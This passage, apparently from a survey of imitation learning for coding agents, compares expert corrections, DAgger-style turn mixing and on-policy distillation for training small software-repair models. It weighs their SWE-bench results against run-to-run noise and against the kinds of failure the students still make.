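The fairest comparison is between 2,000 demonstrations and the slightly smaller mixture of 961 demonstrations and 961 corrections. Replacing about half the demonstrations with corrections gave 23 more repairs, a relative improvement of 13%. The mixture also beat 3,000 demonstrations. Its advantage is probably larger per trained token than per example, since part of each correction is masked. The number of examples doesn't measure the expert's total work, which includes reading the student's history and writing the continuations that the tests rejected.

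In early experiments, mixing demonstrations with corrections worked better than using either alone. One likely reason is that most corrections start in the middle of a repair, and demonstrations supply the expert opening turns they lack. The result also fits Li and Zhang's theory, in which demonstrations teach the usual path and interactive labels cover the states near it. Once the training data included both, adding 1,039 more demonstrations gained only five repairs.

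A second batch of 2,476 SWE-smith tasks was much harder, and the student and expert solved only 12% of them. The researchers used these corrections for one additional data point, which they marked as not directly comparable. More attempts may yield few usable corrections without a better expert or easier problems.

### Results for the 7B student

The 7B experiments used a cheaper expert, a 32B open model trained on demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student had trained on 5,000 of those demonstrations. The researchers made three passes over 4,121 tasks and mixed 1,000 of the original demonstrations back into training, because they had found this necessary to keep the student stable.

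On the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the student's score rose from 13.3% to 17%, or from 40 repairs to 51. On SWE-bench Verified, the best 7B model scored 20.8%. Lauffer and colleagues report a 14% relative gain over behaviour cloning on that benchmark. If the gain refers to the same model, behaviour cloning would have scored about 18.2%.

The gain looks larger when compared with the published 15.2% for a cloned 7B model, but part of that 5.6-point difference may come from additional data, because the cloned model trained on 5,016 trajectories and the corrected one on 8,943. Still, the 7B results suggest that useful corrections require only an expert that repairs software noticeably better than the student, not a frontier model.

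### How much of the lead could be chance

If the two models' results were independent, the difference between scores of 36.0% and 40.0%, each based on 500 results, would have a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. The true standard error should be smaller because both models were tested on the same tasks and tend to solve the same easy ones.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of its agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. One fine-tuned 32B agent averaged 34.4%, close to the scores here, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. At that level of variation, the difference between two runs of the same agent would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

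The standard error for a comparison between two of these students is therefore probably between 2.1 and 3.1 points, and researchers usually look for a difference of about two standard errors. The student's total improvement from 31.2% to 40.0% is very unlikely to be chance. The 4.6-point lead over training on an equal number of demonstrations is 1.5 to 2.2 standard errors, and the best mixture's 4.0-point lead over training on 3,000 demonstrations is 1.3 to 1.9. The 7B student's 3.7-point gain on Lite's 300 tasks is about 1.3 standard errors if the results are treated as independent.

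A modest number of additional runs would settle the question. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on this benchmark takes about nine runs. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a 4-point gain would need about three. Results for individual tasks would also help, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error of the paired difference whenever two models answer the same questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller by pairing results and averaging over repeated runs. Measuring the randomness of training itself would still require training each student more than once.

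The evaluation set-up can matter as much as the training data. The cloned 32B model scored 36.4% in Lauffer and colleagues' evaluation, but its published score is 40.2%, slightly above that of the best corrected student. The researchers were right to compare models in the same set-up, and their other student with 5,000 demonstrations in total scored almost the same as the cloned model, at 36.0%. However, anyone who compared the corrected student with the published figure would conclude that corrections had not helped.

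The evidence moderately favours corrections over more demonstrations. No single comparison is decisive, but corrections had the advantage with two students and two experts, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

### Masking the student's turns

In the clearest ablation, the researchers removed the mask on the student's part of each attempt and trained the 32B student on its own turns as well. Its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost exactly its starting score, even though all of these attempts had passed the tests. The difference is 41 tasks, well outside the noise.

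The yamllint repair shows why this approval is not enough. Without the mask, the student's 29 turns of fruitless reading would count as good behaviour because the expert later fixed the attempt. Cross-entropy training would then make the student more likely to repeat the habits that made the expert's help necessary.

At 32B, the student working alone had a 36% success rate over three passes through the training tasks, but fine-tuning it on the successful attempts also severely lowered its score. At 7B, removing the mask left the Lite score at 17%, and training on the student's complete attempts brought little if any improvement. It is unclear why training on student data hurt the larger model more.

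Student turns can be useful training data. In *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation*, they made up most of the examples that improved a web agent. But the expert had already removed harmful turns, and a further filter removed successful attempts with loops or long detours. A final test cannot detect these problems within an attempt.

### Filtering out repetition

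A very small number of repetitive trajectories harmed the student. At 32B, the filter removed 45 trajectories, 43 with long runs of file reading and two with repeated identical actions. Without the filter, the student's score dropped to 36.4%, though part of that drop could be chance. At 7B, the filter removed 260 trajectories. Without it, the student scored 11% on SWE-bench Lite, lower than its score before training on any corrections.

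The smaller student probably needed the filter more because its expert was an open 32B model, which is itself prone to loops. Masking removes only the student's loops from the loss. If the expert takes over after a history full of file reading and keeps reading files, its turns become training targets.

It is unclear how the filter treats loops that end at the handover. In the yamllint repair, the student reads files more than twenty times in a row, which is enough to trigger the filter if it covers the student's turns. Yet Lauffer and colleagues present the repair as an example from their training data. The filter would discard many of the corrections that show how to get out of a loop if it covered the whole attempt, but not if it covered only the expert's turns.

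### The timing of the handover

Later handovers start from states further from the expert's own, so they should help more if drift is the main problem. The researchers tested this with three sets of 372 corrections, each combined with 372 demonstrations. The 32B student solved 31% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% with turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% with turns 16 to 30.

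Lauffer and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for later handovers, but the best and worst results differ by about eight tasks, which is less than one standard error. None of the three students did much better than the original student's 31.2%, so the experiment could hardly show which handovers help most. The groups also differ in their mix of problems, because a student still working at turn 16 is more likely to have a hard task or to be stuck.

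*Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* points out that an expert who takes over at a random time may interrupt a student that was doing well, or take over long after the mistake that mattered. Lauffer suggests switching when the student gets off track instead, though this requires some way of detecting that it has.

### Which failures became rarer

To see how the students' mistakes changed, the researchers had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed attempt on SWE-bench Verified and choose one cause. Earlier work with this kind of judging found 87% agreement with human labels. The published percentages are hard to compare between students because they are shares of different groups of failures. The figures below for the 32B student are therefore numbers of attempts, converted from those percentages.

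| Cause of failure | Original student | 3,000 demonstrations | 961 corrections, 961 demonstrations | 961 corrections, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 114 | 157 | 126 | 146 |
| Instructions not followed | 104 | 60 | 80 | 59 |
| Syntax error | 18 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Wrong file | 7 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Missed edge case or other fault in a submitted patch | 12 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
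| Tool error, nothing submitted | 17 | 19 | 14 | 15 |
| Context limit, nothing submitted | 12 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Stuck in a loop, nothing submitted | 40 | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| All classified failures | 324 | 319 | 304 | 298 |

Compared with the original student, the best mixture produced 45 fewer failures to follow instructions and 11 fewer loops. Wrong solutions increased by 32, perhaps because some attempts that would have failed earlier now produced a complete but incorrect patch.

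However, demonstrations alone brought nearly the same benefits. The student trained on 3,000 demonstrations failed 60 times by not following instructions and 28 times by looping, compared with 59 and 29 for the student trained on the best mixture. The student trained on the mixture did better mainly because it had 11 fewer wrong solutions and six fewer edits to the wrong file. Chance or the judge's errors could explain differences this small.

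This fits poorly with the usual explanation of why corrections work. Demonstrations rarely show how to leave a loop like the one in the yamllint example, so corrections should have had their clearest advantage there. The categories may hide some of the effect, since a student that escapes a loop and then writes a bad patch counts as a wrong solution. The table shows that the corrected student fails less often, but not that it recovers better from its own mistakes.

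## On-policy distillation: the expert scores every token

LEAP and on-policy expert corrections both need an expert to write either a better version of a turn or the rest of a repair. In on-policy distillation, the expert only scores what the student wrote. The student makes an attempt, and the expert calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. Training makes a token more likely if the expert gives it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the expert gives it a lower one.

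Let $y_j$ be the student's $j$-th token and $c_j$ everything in the context before it. In the simplest version of the method, the token's score is

$$\log \pi_e(y_j\mid c_j)-\log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid c_j)$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.5, the token scores about −3.9 when the expert gives it 0.01 and about 0.6 when the expert gives it 0.9.

As in DAgger, the states come from the student and the labels from the expert, but each label is a probability instead of a written action. The labels also cover more of the student's states. In a corrected turn written by the expert, every token after the first follows the expert's own words. An expert that scores the student's turn also judges what the student does halfway through a command the student has started badly.

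Scoring also takes little compute, because a language model can calculate the probabilities of all the tokens in a text in one pass. The expert processes each attempt once and generates no text. However, unit tests can't check its scores, just as they can't check DAgger's labels.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Averaged over the student's tokens, the negative of this score is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its value depends on which distribution supplies the average:

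$$\text{forward: } \sum_a \pi_e(a)\log\frac{\pi_e(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_e(a)}$$

Suppose that after reading several files, the expert has a 90% chance of running a script to reproduce the bug and a 10% chance of opening another file. One student almost always runs the script, while a second student opens another file 40% of the time.

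| | Expert | Decisive student | Hesitant student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the script | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| Opens another file | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Forward KL from the expert | 0 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Reverse KL from the expert | 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Forward KL favours the hesitant student because the decisive one gives almost no probability to something the expert does one time in ten, whereas reverse KL favours the decisive student because the hesitant one often takes an action the expert rarely takes. In general, forward KL favours covering everything the expert might do, and reverse KL favours sticking to what the expert would most likely do. Reverse KL looks better for a student that keeps rereading files, but it would do little to preserve the second action for the repairs that need it.

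Both measures are zero when the student matches the expert exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the student can't do so. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the theoretical equivalence of the two measures assumes enough capacity and perfect optimisation, conditions that small students of large models rarely meet.

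Minimising forward KL requires only samples of the expert's text. Forward KL equals the cross-entropy minus a term that the student can't change, so supervised fine-tuning on those samples already minimises it. Minimising reverse KL instead requires the expert's probabilities for text that the student wrote.

### Generalized knowledge distillation and MiniLLM

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a large model's probabilities on a fixed set of texts. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated it instead as imitation learning with an interactive expert, citing DAgger. In their method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), a fraction $\lambda$ of the training text comes from the student and the rest from a fixed dataset. The training loss can be forward KL, reverse KL or a measure in between.

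They tested GKD with T5 language models, using an expert of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Training only on student-written text improved on the starting student, on average, by 2.1 times as much as standard distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school mathematics. In summarisation, training on student-written text based on 5% of the articles, without reference summaries, did better than standard distillation with all the articles and their summaries.

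The best divergence depended on the task. Forward KL did well in mathematics, divergences between forward and reverse KL did best in translation, and reverse KL did much better than forward KL when the student learned to follow varied instructions. Reverse KL also made the students' output less diverse.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied reverse KL to whole responses, so each token's score also included the scores of later tokens. Long responses accumulated low scores, which pushed students towards short or empty answers, so Gu and colleagues averaged the scores over length. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, because the expert scored repetition highly, so Gu and colleagues drew each token from a mixture of 80% student and 20% expert. On one test set graded by GPT-4, a 7B LLaMA student trained this way received 76.4% of the marks given to the reference answers,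 compared with 73.6% after fine-tuning on the expert's responses and 79.0% for the 13B expert.

### The Thinking Machines experiments

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu, October 2025) uses a simpler form of reverse KL in which each token's score ignores all later tokens. It needs only a small change to existing reinforcement learning code, replacing the reward with the expert's score. Training can use unfinished attempts because scoring doesn't require a final answer.

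The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. Fine-tuning on 400,000 demonstrations from another model first brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with 77,000 prompts, then raised its score to 70%, a gain equivalent to only three problems.

Lu estimated by extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million demonstrations to reach the same score. On-policy distillation would take about one-ninth as many floating-point operations as that fine-tuning if the demonstrations already existed, and about one-thirtieth as many if the expert had to write them. The calculation overstates the compute needed for distillation because it assumes the expert was Qwen3-32B, when it was actually the smaller Qwen3-8B.

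These ratios leave out the first 400,000 demonstrations, which both routes need. Adding the compute for those demonstrations, based on the same figures, reduces the saving to a factor of about 3.4 with existing demonstrations and 4.4 with new ones. The saving is still large, but on-policy distillation was a small final stage after a lot of ordinary imitation. When the expert has to write the demonstrations, the first 400,000 account for almost 90% of the compute in the distillation route.

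Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In a more controlled test, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the expert for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the expert's performance in fewer than 10 updates instead of 70, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. This saving applies only when the expert has already been trained.

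In another experiment, training on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem was enough to bring the model close to the expert's AIME score. In a separate test, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the expert then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

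### From one answer to many turns

None of these experiments involved an agent. A model solving a mathematics problem writes one continuous answer, whereas an agent's mistakes also change what it sees next. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the standard method works very well for single-turn reasoning but performs worse over many turns, because early errors compound and make the expert's later scores less useful.

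An example from Thinking Machines Lab suggests why. A 4B student model had to say how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The expert gave low scores to the tokens that began the phrases that led the student to its mistake. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding tokens.

Much of an agent's attempt can follow predictably from one mistake. Once a student has written that the fault must be in `linter.py`, opening that file is the natural next step, and an expert reading the history may give it a high probability. Only the original decision is then penalised, and the wasted turns that follow score well. Each score leaves out what comes later, so the penalty on that decision is the same however many turns it wastes.

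Repetition makes this worse, because language models tend to continue a pattern already in their context. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first two turns in the yamllint repair continued the student's pattern of reading, so if it had been scoring tokens instead, it would probably have given further reading high scores. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) lists the reinforcement of repeated thoughts and actions among the risks of matching an agent's tokens to an expert's. The high scores for repeated phrases in *MiniLLM* are an earlier example. A low reverse KL always means that the expert assigns the behaviour high probability, which is why Lu calls it "unhackable", but probable behaviour in a bad state may still be bad.

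Token scores, like cross-entropy on written turns, can penalise harmless differences in wording. *ATOD* (2026) argues that turns are a more natural unit than tokens for deciding where an agent needs the expert's guidance, because the environment responds only at the end of a turn. It also observes that students improve quickly at first but can level off near the expert's performance.

Several of these papers are by researchers who propose replacements for the standard method and so have a reason to stress its faults. Li and colleagues' comparison on software repair and the ALFWorld comparison in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* test more directly how well the standard method works for agents.

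### Probabilities, vocabularies and the cold start

Reverse KL needs the expert's probabilities for the student's tokens. Open-weight models can supply these, but human experts and the many commercial models that return only text can't. The standard method can't use the strongest closed models as experts, but *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a variant, OmniOPD, that works without the expert's raw scores for each token.

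Student and expert must also divide text into the same tokens. If the student writes `linter.py` as two tokens and the expert's vocabulary would use three, the expert has no comparable probability for the student's first token. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* describes a common shortcut that compares only the most probable tokens, chosen from the expert's distribution for forward KL and from the student's for reverse KL. This requires both models to have probabilities for the same token IDs. Converting a whole turn to the expert's vocabulary and scoring it as a unit avoids the mismatch but loses the token-by-token signal. Written corrections don't require a shared vocabulary, so GPT-4o could correct Llama 3 in LEAP.

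The third limit is the cold start. A weak student's first attempts may be so poor that the expert's scores only distinguish between ways of continuing a hopeless attempt. For example, if the student has deleted the file it was supposed to repair, it learns little about repairing software from a high score for its next command. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume the student already writes adequate text, and start from fine-tuned models.

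Reverse KL also makes it hard to learn actions the student rarely takes, because it weights each action by the student's own probability of taking it. Suppose that the expert runs the script with probability 0.9, as before, but the student does so only one time in a million. Raising the student's internal score for that action reduces forward KL at a rate of about 0.9, but reduces reverse KL at a rate of only about 0.000016, which is more than 50,000 times smaller. In practice, the student would almost never try the action, so the expert would rarely get to approve it. Thinking Machines Lab similarly says that fine-tuning can teach the student new behaviour, while reverse KL selects among behaviours the student already has.

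Starting with demonstrations, the usual remedy, doesn't keep the student from going off course during a long attempt. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the expert replace some of the student's actions during the attempt, with a probability that depends on how much the two disagree. This resembles DAgger's mixture policy, except that the expert steps in according to the state instead of a fixed schedule. The method also takes extra compute because the expert has to generate actions again.

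An expert with higher benchmark scores does not necessarily produce a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that distillation succeeds only if the student and expert have compatible ways of thinking and the expert has abilities the student has not already seen in training. This may be why Qwen3-8B worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B as the expert in Lu's experiment.

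### Distributional DAgger

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, keep the student's states but return to the forward direction. Their method, DistIL, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_j H^\times\big(\pi_e(\cdot\mid c_j),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_j)\big)\Big], \qquad H^\times(p,q)=-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

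where $H^\times$ is the cross-entropy. This is DAgger's procedure with the expert's whole distribution as the label. If the probabilities aren't available, samples from the expert can stand in for them, so in principle a closed model or a person could be the expert.

Agrawal and colleagues show with a three-action example that reverse KL can make a student worse even when the expert is better. The last two columns of the table give the rate of change at the start of training under a natural gradient step, which is an idealised update.

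| Action | Reward | Student | Expert | Change with reverse KL | Change with forward cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

The student chooses the mediocre action nine times as often as the expert does, so reverse KL sharply lowers that action's probability. Most of that probability moves to the bad action because the student hardly ever tries the excellent one, which is the cold-start problem again. Forward cross-entropy moves the student in a straight line towards the expert, so the average reward rises from the first step. If training continued and the student could match the expert, it would reach an average reward of 0.325 with either measure, so the drop in reward in this example is temporary.

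The guarantee for forward cross-entropy applies to a small update with the distribution of states held fixed. It assumes that the student's weights allow it to move directly towards the expert, which is a local version of the realizability assumption and is doubtful for small students. A second guarantee applies over many updates, but its bound grows with the largest ratio of the expert's probability to the student's for any action. That ratio is 900,000 in the one-in-a-million example, so this guarantee is also weak for a student that starts far from its expert.

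Unlike DAgger, which takes the visited states as given and improves the student's actions there, DistIL also lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high cross-entropy later. This could penalize an agent's early mistakes for their later effects, which token-by-token scores don't capture. However, cross-entropy is also high whenever the expert is uncertain, so this term may steer the student away from states that are merely difficult.

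The evidence for this term is mixed. In a two-step example from Agrawal and colleagues, using the term raises the reward from 1/3 to 2/5, but the example rewards one of the actions the term favours. If it rewarded the action the term discourages, the same training would lower the reward from 1/3 to 1/5. In their experiment on materials science questions, removing the term made results worse and less stable, but Lu found no benefit from counting later tokens with reverse KL.

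In the main experiments, the expert was a copy of the student's own model that also received feedback, such as a successful attempt, an error log or a reference solution. After five hours of training on science questions, the 8B Qwen3 student averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO (a reverse-KL method) and 71.1% with the better of two versions of reinforcement learning from outcome reward. With a 7B Olmo 3 student, the scores were 71.9%, 68.8% and 62.7%. DistIL's lead was largest in physics, but another method came first in some subjects. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, DistIL solved 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and reinforcement learning 40.5%.

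The mathematics experiment is more informative about corrections because it includes ordinary fine-tuning as a comparison. The starting model never solved any of the 738 training problems, so reinforcement learning had no signal. On AIME 2025, the 4B student scored 50.3% before training, 43.1% after fine-tuning and 55.3% with DistIL. The next-best method, which also labels the student's own text, reached 51.5%, behind DistIL by about one problem in 30. DistIL's 12-point lead over fine-tuning is better evidence that the source of the states matters, although the two methods also use the solutions differently.

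Training the student on the expert's 100 most probable tokens at each position worked slightly better than training on the whole vocabulary, while training on only the most probable token did clearly worse. A written correction also supplies only one token at each position, so it may leave out useful information about the alternatives. DistIL's advantages for agents remain untested, because all of these tasks end with a single answer and the experiments didn't use a person or a closed model as the expert.

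## Student and expert taking turns on software repairs

In May 2026, Li and colleagues compared DAgger with demonstrations, distillation and reinforcement learning on software repair, starting from the same small models each time. Their best method stays close to the original DAgger. At each turn of an attempt, a weighted coin flip determines whether the student or the expert acts. The expert records what it would do in every state they reach, even when the student acts, and the student trains on those records.

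### Six turns of a repair

The coin gives a turn to the expert with probability $\beta$, as in the mixture policy of 2011. With $\beta$ at 0.6, six turns of the yamllint repair might go like this:

| Turn | Who acts | What the program executes | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert | Search the code for "ignore" | Search the code for "ignore" |
| 2 | Student | Open `linter.py` | Open `config.py` |
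| 3 | Student | Open `linter.py` again | Open `config.py` |
| 4 | Expert | Open `config.py` at line 100 | Open `config.py` at line 100 |
| 5 | Student | Fix one of the two faulty checks | Write a script that reproduces the problem |
| 6 | Expert | Run a script, which still fails | Run a script, which still fails |

The student's three turns stay in its context but don't count toward the loss. At turn 6 the expert has to respond to a half-finished edit that it wouldn't have made itself, a situation that ordinary demonstrations rarely contain. Its response shows the student how to find out what is missing.

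Nobody runs the script that the expert proposes at turn 5, so that label has no outcome to check. But the shared attempt continues to the end, which partly answers Lauffer's objection that DAgger gives language-model agents no full trajectories. Li and colleagues make little use of how attempts end. They discard those without a valid patch but keep the rest, whether or not the patch passes the tests.

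### How much the student gets to act

Training has five rounds, each with a new batch of 512 tasks. The expert takes every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three, so the student takes 28% of the turns on average. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's share to shrink towards zero, but here it never drops below 60%. The student also trains for three passes on each new batch, whereas the original DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far.

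This schedule limits which mistakes the training data can contain. When the student takes 40% of the turns, its longest run in a 40-turn attempt is typically three or four turns. A run as long as the 29 straight turns of file reading in the real yamllint repair would have a probability of about three in a trillion. The student therefore learns to recover from short slips but hardly ever sees how to get out of a long loop.

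Li and colleagues' second variant does reach such states. The student takes the first $\kappa$ turns and the expert finishes the attempt. They draw $\kappa$ from 0 to 40, because their students' attempts usually end within about 40 turns. They name this variant after AggreVaTe, but it is closer to on-policy expert corrections. However, according to their appendix, the expert also labels the student's opening turns, which Lauffer and colleagues only mask.

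Li and colleagues present turn mixing as a way to rely less on long expert completions. The expert executes fewer turns this way, but it doesn't write less, because it writes an action at every turn in both variants.

### One formula for five methods

The objective that Li and colleagues use to compare post-training methods, which the opening section gave in a shorter form, describes one round of training:

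$$\theta_{i+1}=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a(\cdot\mid s)}\big[w(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]-\lambda\,\Omega_i(\theta)$$

The optional term $\Omega_i$ penalises large changes to the student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The update treats the states, actions and weights as fixed data, so only $\log\pi_\theta$ changes. The methods differ in three choices.

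| Method | States $p_s$ | Actions $p_a$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (SFT) | Expert's | Expert's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student's | Student's | Advantage $A(s,a)$ |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | $\log\pi_e(a\mid s)-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ |
| Turn mixing | From attempts with a coin toss at each turn | Expert's | 1 |
| Expert completion | From attempts the student starts and the expert finishes | Expert's | 1 |

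The advantage measures how much better an attempt went than expected. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning method in this comparison, the student attempts each task several times. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, every action in those two has a weight of about 1.73, and every action in the other six about −0.58. If all eight fail, all the weights are zero. Rejection sampling also fits the formula, with a weight of 1 for attempts that pass the tests and 0 for the others.

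According to the table, turn mixing differs from SFT only in the states, so comparing the two should show how much the states matter. Turn mixing differs from distillation in all three choices, so a lead over distillation could come from any of them.

The formula ignores how training a better action at turn 5 changes the states at turns 6 and 7, because the update treats those states as given. Reinforcement learning accounts for this effect through the advantage, which depends on how the whole attempt turned out. Turn mixing instead gives every expert action a weight of 1, so an action that prevents twenty wasted turns counts as much as a routine one.

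### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The students were Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B, and the expert was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight coding model with 30 billion parameters. Training tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues with executable tests. Li and colleagues trained on 2,338 of these tasks and held out another 100. Every agent ran in OpenHands, which provided tools for running shell commands, editing files and declaring the task finished. Each attempt was limited to 100 turns and 64,000 tokens of context.

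Li and colleagues tested on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 34, from the plotting library Matplotlib, failed to build on their system. They estimate from spot checks that leaving these out changes the scores by less than 1%.

| Training | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-bench Verified | 4B, holdout | 8B, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% | 5% | 2% |
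| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% | 8% | 4% |
| Demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% | 15% | 12% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% | 16% | 16% |
| Expert completion | 24.5% | 27.3% | 16% | 17% |
| Turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% | 17% | 19% |

Turn mixing had the best result in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved about 18 more tasks than distillation with the 4B model and 17 more with the 8B model.

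If the results are independent, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The lead over distillation is then 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors for each student, or about 1.8 for the two combined. The lead over demonstrations averages 5.4 points across the two students, about 2.7 standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. Turn mixing's lead over expert completion is 1.3 standard errors with both students combined.

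Li and colleagues used greedy decoding in evaluation, which always takes the most probable token, but scores can still vary between runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B ten times with greedy decoding in one agent program, its score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They found no sign that greedy runs vary less than runs with ordinary sampling, because the software that runs the model introduces small differences of its own. Some gaps in the table are therefore too small to interpret. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36 runs, so a single run can't show whether distillation's half-point lead over demonstrations at 4B is real.

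The holdout is even less informative. It shows that every method with an expert beat the untrained student, but it can't rank those methods. Turn mixing beat distillation by one task at 4B and three at 8B. Each task is worth one percentage point, and the difference between two scores near 17% has a standard error of about five points.

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* provides better evidence for mixing turns, though on other tasks. It adds expert turns to distillation and compares the result with distillation alone, so it tests the effect of the expert's turns more directly than Li and colleagues' comparison does. The expert's share of turns falls smoothly from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training, after which the student acts alone. Training uses the usual reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the expert's turns, so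 that the student also learns actions it would rarely try. With students of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and a text game about science experiments, adding expert turns raised success rates by an average of 25.5% relative to ordinary distillation. The gain was largest for the smallest student, at 32.8%.

### Whether students stay closer to the expert

Lauffer and colleagues had measured drift only in students trained on demonstrations, but Li and colleagues also measured it after the other kinds of training. They had the 4B student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks once each, and calculated the average reverse KL divergence per token between student and expert in the states the student reached.

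With demonstrations, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With turn mixing and with expert completion, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there, ending about 20% lower than with demonstrations. At a budget of 3,000 training samples, distillation was still near 0.126, while both DAgger variants were already close to 0.10.

Li and colleagues attribute the rebound to covariate shift, since demonstrations don't cover the states that the trained student reaches. Overfitting could also explain it. Li and colleagues plot their results against "effective" training samples, and budgets of 3,000 or more must include repeated passes, because turn mixing collected at most 2,560 attempts and the demonstration set had only 684. At the same budget, the student trained on demonstrations has probably seen each example several times more often than the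 student trained with turn mixing. A student that memorises a small dataset would drift from the expert in the states the expert reaches, as well as in its own. Measuring the divergence on new expert attempts would help separate the two explanations, because covariate shift alone would not raise it there.

The scores over training don't settle the matter either. On a fixed subset of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the student trained on demonstrations peaked at 20% and finished at 19%, a difference of one task. Turn mixing's early lead over distillation was larger, at 20% to 13% on this subset after 3,000 samples. This fits the idea that expert turns help a student whose own first attempts make no progress.

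The curriculum study measured a similar quantity, the expert's perplexity on the student's tokens, which is high when the expert assigns those tokens low probability. With ordinary distillation, perplexity rose from turn to turn and barely improved between 100 and 200 training steps. Mixing in expert turns lowered it at every turn. The researchers interpret high perplexity as a sign that the expert has become uncertain and its guidance unreliable. But perplexity is also high when the expert confidently predicts one action and the student takes another, which is when the expert's guidance is most useful. The entropy of the expert's own predictions would measure its uncertainty better.

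### What the students still get wrong

Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign one main cause to each failed attempt on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows approximate task counts for the 4B student, out of 466, calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Demonstrations | Distillation | Expert completion | Turn mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 107 | 109 | 114 | 127 |
| Wrong solution | 194 | 221 | 225 | 212 |
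| Wrong file | 83 | 67 | 53 | 65 |
| Syntax or runtime error | 71 | 62 | 61 | 52 |
| Nothing submitted | 11 | 7 | 13 | 10 |

Compared with demonstrations, turn mixing led to about 18 fewer edits to the wrong file and 19 fewer patches that didn't run, but wrong solutions increased by 18. Expert completion had the fewest edits to the wrong file. Li and colleagues suggest that long continuations teach the student to find the right place in the code, but the difference from turn mixing is only 12 tasks.

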